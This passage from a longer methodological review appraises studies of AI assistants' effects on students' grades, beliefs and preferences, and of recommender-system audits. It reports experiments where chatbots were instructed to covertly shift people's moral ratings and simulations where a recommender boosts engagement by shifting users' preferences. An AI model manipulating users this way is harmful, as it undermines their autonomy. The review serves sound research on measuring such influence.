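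Strömberg and colleagues also argue that their 20% is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues. But that 17% was about 0.2 SD, and the Chinese loss in mathematics alone was about four times as large. Months of unrestricted use could do more harm than a few practice sessions, but the Turkish trial does not confirm an effect this large.

The reported changes in study also seem too small to cause such a loss. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on homework, only 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn, and that students probably handed other schoolwork to AI too.

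It is stranger that the largest losses, averaging 27%, were in the social sciences, because students reported using AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%). Only 30% to 40% reported using it for each of the other subjects. About 80% of students used AI, so at most half of those users can have used it for a social science such as geography. If AI lowered scores only in the subjects students used it for, those who used it for a social science must have lost at least 54% there to produce the 27% average. So either students greatly under-reported their use, or AI also lowered their scores in subjects they didn't use it for, perhaps by weakening their study habits, or something else was lowering the users' scores.

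### Start dates and falling effort

Difference-in-differences compares scores before and after each student started using AI, so wrong start dates can distort the result. Strömberg and colleagues consider two kinds of error. If students reported a date that was too late, their scores would have started falling before that date, but the data show no such early fall. If they reported one that was too early, such as when they registered an account, the fall would look slower than it was. This might explain some of the six-month build-up but would not change the size of the full loss.

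Students' memories could also be wrong in a more damaging way, because they filled in the survey after seeing their results. A student whose marks collapsed in March might wrongly remember starting to use AI regularly that month. Errors like this would produce steady scores before the reported date and a sharp fall after it, even if AI had not caused the fall.

Some of the earliest dates when students said they started using AI are hard to believe. Those who reported starting in October 2022 had lost about 25% on monthly exams by early 2023, but ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. It was also banned in mainland China, though some students got around the ban, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. The two-year losses on the entrance exams depend entirely on students who said they had started by June 2023.

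Even if the dates are perfect, students might turn to AI because their effort or circumstances were already changing. Demombynes gives the example of children whose parents leave to work elsewhere. These children often do much worse at school. If they also start using AI, the estimated effect of AI will include the effect of their parents' absence.

Strömberg and colleagues respond that only five students who weren't using AI had their average fall by more than 20% over six months. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if severe setbacks were common, they should have shown up among the non-users in those years. This is a good argument that setbacks don't explain the whole loss, since most AI users would have to have had one. Smaller setbacks could still account for part of the loss, and Demombynes thinks the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

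Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the researchers give little information about the quality of the exams and measured homework time only indirectly, as the time between opening and submitting an assignment, which can include breaks such as dinner. The concern about exams is less serious, because the estimated loss was similar (23%) on county-wide exams that gave every school the same questions. Those exams also make it unlikely that teachers created the result by changing their own tests. Students who never used AI did not do noticeably better or worse when more of their classmates used it.

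The records are good evidence that students who started using AI fell behind, and AI probably caused some of this. They are much weaker evidence that it caused a 20% loss, and even weaker evidence that losses keep growing for two years. A study using start dates from the apps' logs would resolve much of the doubt.

### Problems that are easy or hard to give to a chatbot

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, the online mathematics platform of the publisher McGraw Hill, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. Four of its researchers work for McGraw Hill. The study compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. This is difference-in-differences with two types of problem in place of two groups of students.

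The researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at learning a topic between 2015 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or a cumulative 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who probably had less freedom to use chatbots.

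Before ChatGPT, college students were getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Ignoring this trend makes the later fall look too small, because the trend ran in the opposite direction. Adjusting for it increases the college estimate to 35.8%.

Students might also have become faster because they had improved at word problems, or because ALEKS had made the problems easier. To examine this, the researchers added a third comparison using a placement test that more than 400 American colleges give to new students. Some students take it under supervision and others alone at home. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over eleven quarters.

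| Word problems relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | no change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Each comparison removes a different set of explanations:

- The change over time on word problems alone could have many causes, including weaker students or a faster website.
- Subtracting the change on graph problems removes causes that affect both types equally.
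- Subtracting the supervised result from the unsupervised one removes causes that affect word problems equally in both settings, such as simpler wording or better reading skills.

The supervised change in time per question is zero, so the third subtraction leaves the whole 11.6%. Simpler wording would have made supervised students faster too. By far the most likely explanation is that unsupervised students used AI during the test.

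The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds lowers this to about 53%, and an 85% rise increases it to about 74%. ALEKS normally chooses questions to suit the student, so these estimates come from a small set of questions that it assigned at random. There were 6,698 supervised answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

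The opposite results in the two settings do not rule out other explanations for the supervised loss, though the researchers argue that they do. Suppose something unrelated to AI, such as weaker reading skills, cut the odds on word problems by 25% in both settings. If students at home also used AI during the test, and this multiplied their odds by about 2.5, the unsupervised odds would be 0.75 × 2.5, or almost 1.9 times their old level. That is close to the reported 85% rise, even though AI has not harmed learning in this scenario.

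The supervised loss therefore still depends on word and graph problems having parallel trends. The researchers found no sign that these trends differed before ChatGPT, but the records for these questions begin in mid-2020, so all the pre-ChatGPT data come from the pandemic and its aftermath.

A more useful third comparison would involve students who hardly changed how they studied, such as ten-year-olds, who spent as long as ever on word problems. If their supervised scores on word problems fell as much as older students' did, AI would be an unlikely cause. If only the older students' scores fell, the case against AI would be much stronger. Researchers would also need to follow the same students from practice to test. The records of study time and the placement tests cover different groups, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

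This design will also get harder to use. Newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser, so graph problems no longer serve as a comparison unaffected by AI.

### Checks to demand

A reader who meets a new study of this kind should look for:

- several results from before anyone started using AI, to show whether the groups were moving together
- start dates from logs, or at least from a survey that students answered before they knew their results
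- an outcome that AI could not have affected, such as an exam taken before it was available
- the loss per student who actually used AI for the subject, to see whether it is believable
- the size of the error in parallel trends that would remove the result (in the ALEKS study, an unrelated fall of 2.6% a quarter in the odds on word problems would be enough)
- an account of who is missing, including students who changed school and, where only some tests are supervised, how colleges decided who took those

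Even a study that passes every check would estimate only an access effect. The Chinese records show the month each student started using AI, but not what the AI wrote. The students used several chatbots, which changed over the 30 months, and the estimate combines the effects of all of them. The estimate also applies to students who chose to start using AI, so it may not predict what would happen if a school gave an assistant to everyone. The ALEKS records don't identify AI users, so they can only show how results changed once chatbots were widely available.

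Researchers could estimate a behaviour effect if a company updated its assistant in some schools a term earlier than in others and the records listed which version each student had. But school records contain nothing about how a company trained its model, so researchers can't use them to isolate a training effect.

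## Tracking beliefs and preferences over repeated use

Researchers have to ask students about their beliefs and preferences repeatedly over months, because belief drift (a gradual change in a user's opinions or confidence) may be too slow to show up after one conversation. School records can show that a student's marks fell or that she finished her homework faster, but not whether she has become surer that nuclear power is dangerous or would now rather get help from an assistant than from her teacher.

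### Designing the surveys

Suppose Ines's school offers an assistant to half its students by lottery, and all of them answer the same survey every month from September to February. The students form a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly. The first survey has to come before anyone uses the assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT but did not measure emotional dependence until participants had used it for a week, so they could not detect any change during that week.

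The survey should mix questions that have known answers, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, with contested ones, such as whether the voting age should be 16. Researchers can use the first kind to tell whether students have become better informed, but can use the second only to tell which way their opinions moved.

Students should rate each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), because their confidence can change even when their opinion doesn't. In both September and February, Ines might doubt that antibiotics kill viruses, but rate the statement 40 the first time and 5 the second. That is an improvement, unless the assistant has made her more confident in all her beliefs, including the wrong ones.

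The survey should include some topics that students never discuss with the assistant. Researchers should assign the discussion topics at random, because students who chose their own would discuss whatever was already on their minds. The comparison group accounts for news events and for students getting used to the survey, and the undiscussed topics help explain any difference that remains. If the views of the assistant's users change only on topics they discussed, the conversations probably caused the change, but if their views change equally on every topic, the cause may be more general, such as a new way of answering surveys.

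The researchers should also save the assistant's replies, since an update could change its answers during the study. They should survey everyone again at least a month after access to the assistant ends. A change in beliefs or preferences that disappears by then may only have reflected recent conversations.

### How small a drift a panel can detect

Suppose the panel has 500 people in each arm and six monthly surveys, and that chance makes each answer vary around the person's true opinion with an SD of 12 points. Researchers fit a straight line to each person's six answers and compare the average slopes of the two arms. The smallest difference they can detect with 80% power is:

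2.8 × √(2σ² / (n × S))

- 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, the two thresholds used earlier to work out how many students a trial needs.
- σ is the measurement error, here 12 points.
- n is the number of people per arm, here 500.
- S reflects how spread out the surveys are. It adds up each survey's squared distance in months from the midpoint of the series: 2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5² = 17.5.

The answer is about 0.5 points a month, or 2.5 points over the five months.

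This calculation assumes that everyone in an arm drifts at the same true rate. In practice, one student may be warming to nuclear power while another is turning against it, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If true rates vary between people with an SD of 2 points a month, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.6 points a month, or 3.1 over five months. Surveying people more often reduces measurement error but not this variation, which only a larger panel can average out.

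The panel could detect a drift of 0.6 points a month from the first and last surveys alone, assuming no variation in true slopes. The four surveys in between add little precision, but they show when a drift began and whether it levelled off.

Even a panel this large could miss serious effects on a minority, because those effects would barely move the average. An assistant that agrees with everyone could also push supporters and opponents of nuclear power further apart without changing the average. Researchers therefore need to measure both the change in the average and whether people move away from the middle of the scale.

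Of the studies below that followed people for several weeks, the two largest kept 29% and 39% of those who signed up. At those rates, researchers would have to enrol between 2,600 and 3,400 people to have 1,000 in the analysis. Dropout this high can also bias the results if people who dislike an assistant's views are more likely to stop using it.

### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

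The chatbot raised accuracy on the items participants discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But on new items, which participants judged alone straight after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Phrases agreeing with the chatbot, such as "you're right", also appeared in 28.5% of participants' messages, up from 20.9% at the start.

The study had no comparison group that judged news without a chatbot, so the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with AI. Participants may have got bored, or the later items may have been harder. Almost all of the fall was on fake items, whereas boredom would probably have reduced accuracy on real items too. Harder fakes would fit that pattern well. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help show whether people had lost skill or come to rely on the chatbot.

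The tests at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on those tests fell by 6.8 points over the month, and the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think the larger fall after using the chatbot reflects short-term dependence or fatigue. But the gap between the two falls is 8.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 6, so it may be due to chance. The study provides only weak evidence that a month of conversations worsened people's judgement, and no evidence of improvement.

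The growing agreement is also hard to interpret. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items the chatbot had misjudged, so agreeing with it was nearly always right. Participants may have become less critical, or they may have noticed that the chatbot was reliable and sensibly agreed with it more often.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight actions, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each action, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the action again. For four of the actions, the researchers told the chatbot to change the person's rating without revealing its aim. For the other four, the chatbot discussed a neutral topic,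 such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the actions once more.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even grew. The evidence for the immediate effect is convincing, but the evidence that it lasted is much weaker because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a group's answers average 50 and two surveys a month apart have a correlation of 0.8. People who answered 80 the first time will average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, because some of them answered 80 partly by chance.

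In Hong Kong, the chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it pushed ratings toward the middle, where they would tend to drift anyway. The stable average after neutral chats doesn't rule out this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings would cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by looking separately at actions that people had rated above 5 before a neutral chat. These ratings barely changed during the five minutes, so regression can't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, they fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion persisted, but it also implies that the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed. They did not test whether any gap remained after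 two weeks.

Participants' views on punishment also suggest that the change was shallow. People who had come to see an action as less immoral did not want to punish it significantly less, either straight away or two weeks later.

A comparison group that starts with equally extreme answers shows how much of a change is regression to the mean. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, so their ratings were likely to fall when they were asked again. Belief fell by 1.4 points out of 100 among people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI, and by 14.6 among those whose AI argued against the theory. Regression therefore explains little of the immediate change, though a longer gap between surveys would have left more time for it.

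### Four weeks of debate in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a panel study. In it, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same topic and the same randomly assigned model throughout. There were four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

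After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. In a separate analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Across the project's ratings, the median change from one week to the next was about 10 points. Measurement error alone could produce this, since the median change would also be about 10 points if no opinions had changed and each answer had an error of 10.5 points.

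Participants' reported convictions were stable, but the question could have missed real drift because it asked about their "initial arguments." Participants began each week's conversation by writing at least 50 words on their position, so by the fourth session the phrase could mean the arguments they had written three weeks earlier or those they had written that day. Someone who had changed sides could be 90% convinced of the new arguments and appear not to have changed their mind.

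The study also can't show what the conversations caused. Every participant talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group. They rated their convictions only afterward, so there is no measure of what they thought beforehand. The 770 participants were the most persistent of the 2,644 people who registered.

### Preferring AI to people

A change in whom students turn to may matter as much as a change in their beliefs. Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI to study such a change in 981 adults in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

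Before and after, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The increase depended on what they had talked about:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
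| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This is the same trial that Fang and colleagues reported in 2025, with the same participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Fang and colleagues point out that it had no group without a chatbot, and say that holidays or the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness they found over the month. Without such a group, the trial also can't show whether using a chatbot caused the overall rise in preference for AI.

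The comparison between topics is more informative because the researchers assigned topics at random. Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high for people who discussed personal topics as for those who discussed non-personal ones.

But the groups already differed on the first day, by 11.4 points between the personal and non-personal topic groups. If the three groups were about the same size, random assignment would typically leave a gap of about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Dropout is a more likely one, because 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were left in the analysis, and people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been quicker to abandon daily personal conversations. Adjusting for first-day preferences removes some of this bias, but the people who stayed may also have been the most likely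 to warm to AI.

Shorter experiments provide stronger evidence of an immediate shift. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human. However, the human was a stranger, whereas Ines would more often be choosing between an assistant and a friend. Neither the month-long trial nor these experiments recorded whom people turned to afterwards.

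### Chatbots told to persuade

The researchers behind these studies gave their chatbots very different instructions:

| Study | People analysed | Contact with the chatbot | What the chatbot was told to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 67 | Three sessions in four weeks | Persuade people of the right answer |
| Teng and colleagues | 47 at two weeks | One session | Move ratings towards the other side of the scale |
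| Carrillo and colleagues | 770 | Four weekly sessions | Point out fallacies and stay on the topic |
| Shi and colleagues | 981 | Daily for 28 days | Nothing special, or speak in a set style |

Only the ChatGPT trial resembles ordinary use, and even there the researchers required daily conversations and often chose the topic. In Italy, the interface also encouraged people to challenge the model. The Hong Kong experiment shows how an assistant can affect someone's judgements when instructed to change them. It doesn't show that an assistant would do so while helping with homework, and it didn't test the effects of training, because the assistant was following written instructions.

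An assistant can influence people even when it hasn't been told to persuade them. It could lean one way on a contested question, or agree with whatever the user already thinks. Researchers can estimate this effect by varying the assistant's stance and keeping everything else the same. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots in a single session with 83 people. Opinions changed for 59% of people whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those whose chatbot supported them. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. About a third of people changed their opinion even with a chatbot that supported them, so a count of changed opinions means little without a comparison.

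The ChatGPT trial also compared a text chatbot with one that had an expressive voice. After adjusting for how long participants talked each day, Fang and colleagues found that those with the expressive voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. But the voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, and adjusting for something the voice changed can distort the estimate.

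### Learning a fact or trusting the source

Suppose Ines uses an assistant for months and becomes more confident that vaccines are safe. She may have learned how researchers test vaccines, or she may believe it because the assistant said so. Her survey answers would be the same in both cases, but if she is only deferring, a mistaken or biased assistant could just as easily make her less confident.

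Costello and colleagues tried to separate evidence from trust by changing one feature of a persuasive conversation at a time. The 1,290 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most then talked to an AI that argued against it with facts. The other conversations differed as follows:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
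| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its responses short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In a larger analysis of three experiments, though, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect. People with low trust still moved by 10.7 points, which counts against the claim in the title of Carrillo and colleagues' paper that AI can persuade only susceptible people. Their evidence is that Italians who trusted AI more said it had changed their opinions more, but those who trusted it less could still have changed theirs a little.

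The comparisons in the table could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so they could have missed a modest role for deference. Participants also mostly had to take the AI's facts on trust. Invented evidence might have persuaded them just as well, so changing one's beliefs in response to evidence does not prove that one can judge it.

A panel could test for deference more directly by including a few questions on which the assistant is wrong. If students' answers move towards its mistakes as readily as towards its correct answers, they are deferring. Neither the news study nor the fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) could test this, because the AI was right about every item in both. Researchers would have to correct the mistakes before the study ended, and the correction would also be a useful test. Students who accepted a claim only on the assistant's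 word should abandon it once they learn that the assistant was wrong, while students who had other reasons might not.

Researchers could also ask students to explain their answers, or to judge a related claim they had never discussed. A student who understands why a vaccine trial needs a comparison group should be able to find the flaw in a claim about a herbal remedy that was tested without one.

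### When people guess the purpose

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this demand characteristics. A survey that asks about an assistant and the participant's opinions contains plenty of these cues, and a monthly survey repeats them. Some questions practically suggest the answer. Talk2AI asked "How much has this conversation changed your opinion?", and a polite participant may not want to say "not at all". It is less suggestive to have participants rate their opinion at two different times and subtract the earlier rating from the later one.

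Participants who know what a study is testing may bias its results less than it seems. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, 73% of participants correctly named effects on political attitudes as one purpose of the study. The researchers used official records to identify people who had falsely said they voted, because they expected this group to be more likely to give answers that sounded good. The experiment's effects were nearly the same in this group as among people who had reported their voting accurately.

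Both studies are reassuring about surveys in general, but neither tested people who had talked to the same assistant for months. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and can tell a randomly chosen group its purpose. When Costello and colleagues revealed the AI's aim, the AI's persuasive effect was not detectably different. On political topics, however, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation offered some protection. Because a warning can change how much an AI persuades people as well as how honestly they answer, researchers should not treat it purely as a check on the survey.

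Researchers can also underestimate how much participants notice. Teng and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot that tried to influence them about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, and concluded that they were unaware of the attempts. But someone can recognise an attempt at persuasion and still find it unconvincing, or enjoy the argument. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

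### When the scale changes its meaning

Months of use can also change how people understand a question. In September, Ines may say she is 80% sure that nuclear power is dangerous. She has never heard a good argument against that view. By February she has heard several and answered them to her own satisfaction, but she also has a stricter idea of what being sure requires, so she says 70% even though her belief is firmer.

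When a survey measures something with several questions, researchers can check whether the answers relate to each other in the same way at each wave. Carrillo and colleagues did this for their questions about trust in AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, and both sets narrowly passed. The check doesn't work for single-question measures, such as the ones they used for conviction and opinion change. It can also miss a shift that affects every question equally, because that looks the same as a real change.

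The survey could include the same example at every wave, such as a student who has read two articles about nuclear power and found one persuasive, and ask how sure that student should be. If Ines answers 60 in September and 45 in February, she has probably changed how she uses the scale, since the example hasn't changed. Researchers can take that into account when they compare her other answers.

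## Auditing what the assistant shows and says to different users

Surveys and tests can show that students have changed, but they don't record what the assistant said to them. Ines and her classmate Tom may type the same question and get different replies because the assistant remembers their earlier conversations or the company updated it overnight. An audit measures such differences without access to the company's code. Researchers developed most audit methods for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos people see on social media.

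### Test accounts on TikTok

Researchers run test accounts, often called sock puppets, to imitate users. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 of these accounts a week for 27 weeks. On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, it watched whatever TikTok recommended, pausing for an hour after every ten videos.

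Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Differences in the videos' likes, views and shares did not explain the gap.

The researchers paired accounts from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of recommendations, so the gap reflects only TikTok's response to what an account had watched. The gap doesn't show why TikTok responded that way or what a real viewer would have seen. A real Democrat would probably swipe past many Republican videos, and TikTok would adjust its recommendations.

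Test accounts are also unreliable. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, partly because TikTok detected and closed some of the accounts. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the study about two months early.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

A person who gets partisan recommendations might have watched just as many partisan videos without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used the viewing records of real Americans to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's taste (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). For each of 125 people, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top sidebar recommendation.

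The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. So at that time YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the videos these viewers chose themselves.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing into two or three days and acknowledge that YouTube might respond differently to viewing at normal speed.

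The method cannot show whether YouTube shaped its viewers' preferences, a limitation that matters more for studies of learning. The people whose histories the bots copied had been using YouTube all along, so if its recommendations had gradually given someone a taste for partisan videos, the method would count that taste as the viewer's own. Similarly, comparing what Ines asks for with what her assistant offers could not show that the assistant had taught her to ask for answers.

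### What real people see

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies own most of the data on how people use recommenders and are reluctant to share it. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their own data. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 784 people installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of X's two feeds. One feed was algorithmic, and the other showed posts from followed accounts, newest first.

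Both feeds came from the same person at the same time, so the differences between them show what the algorithm added and removed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Only 13% of the people who completed the first survey ran the extension, and they may not be typical. Donated data also can't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

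### Changing the feed and measuring the person

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to change it for some of them at random. The largest such experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram from late September to late December 2020, in a partnership between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

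In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. A large change in what people see can therefore have little effect on what they think, at least over three months.

Smaller changes in a feed can matter if they target the right content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. Then, for a week, a browser extension moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts down some people's feeds and added such posts to others'. Afterwards, people rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those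 who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

Both results were barely statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as expected. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

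An extension of this kind could also run an experiment on an assistant without the company's help. For instance, it could hide full answers from a randomly chosen group of students until they have attempted the problem. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide, explains that extensions can edit posts as well as reorder them, and recommends recording what people saw in place of anything removed. For Ines, that record would show whether she tried the problem or opened another chatbot.

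### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

Gauthier and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2023, randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect, which may explain the null results on Facebook.

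People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that users who later leave the algorithmic feed keep seeing posts from the accounts they found through it. The Facebook experiments only tested removing the algorithmic feed from people who had already used it for years.

But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, though the adjustment can't rule out differences in personality.

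A school trial could miss an assistant's effect on how students learn. If a class has used the assistant for two years and researchers take it away from half the students for a term, they may find no difference between the halves, because both have kept the habits they formed with it. A better trial would also randomise when new students start using it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative feed rankings with unaltered feeds among 9,386 users, and reports lower polarisation under the alternatives without a loss of engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds in many different months. The switch raised engagement in about a third of the months and lowered it in the rest, so an experiment that covers only a few weeks may not predict the effect at other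 times.

### Estimating how a recommender changes preferences

Feed experiments reveal a change only after people have gone through it. Two years before their paper on changing reward functions, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict the change before a company releases a new recommender. It has four steps:

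- Collect records of what an existing recommender offered people and what they chose.
- Train a model to infer each person's preferences from these records. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing an item *x* is proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is how much the person values *x* and β is how consistently they pick what they value.
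- Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history, updates their preferences and repeats.
- Compare the result with a baseline of natural change, which is how preferences would have moved if the recommender had offered items at random.

They measure the shift by valuing the items people choose under the new recommender in two ways, by the preferences people end up with and by the preferences they would have had under the baseline. A large gap between the two values means that people like the items mainly because the recommender changed their preferences.

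| Recommender | Value by the preferences it produced | Value by natural preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Same, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, from users who would have disliked its choices if their preferences had changed naturally.

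These figures use the users' true preferences, which were known because the users were simulated. When preferences were estimated from choices alone, the gap was 3.53 for the recommender that planned ahead, less than half its true size, and 1.54 for the penalised one, about twice its true size. The method still ranked the two correctly, so it may be better at comparing systems than at measuring how much each one changes people.

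Carroll and colleagues simulated the users, the way their preferences changed and the records of their past choices, and designed the setting so that a recommender could gain by shifting preferences. The results show that the method can work, but not that any real recommender shifts preferences in this way.

The method could be tried on an assistant that lets students choose between a hint and a full answer. Suppose Ines's classmates choose the answer 60% of the time in September and 80% in February. Under the same assumption about choices, the strength of their preference for answers is the logarithm of the odds that they choose one, which rises from ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, an increase of 0.98. A second group uses an assistant that picks between hints and answers at random, except on a few test problems where the students choose. If this group goes from 60% to 65%, its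 preference rises by 0.21, and the other 0.77 of the classmates' increase is due to the assistant. Researchers would have to use the same test problems for both groups, since students may also want more answers because the work has become harder.

### Paired accounts and memory

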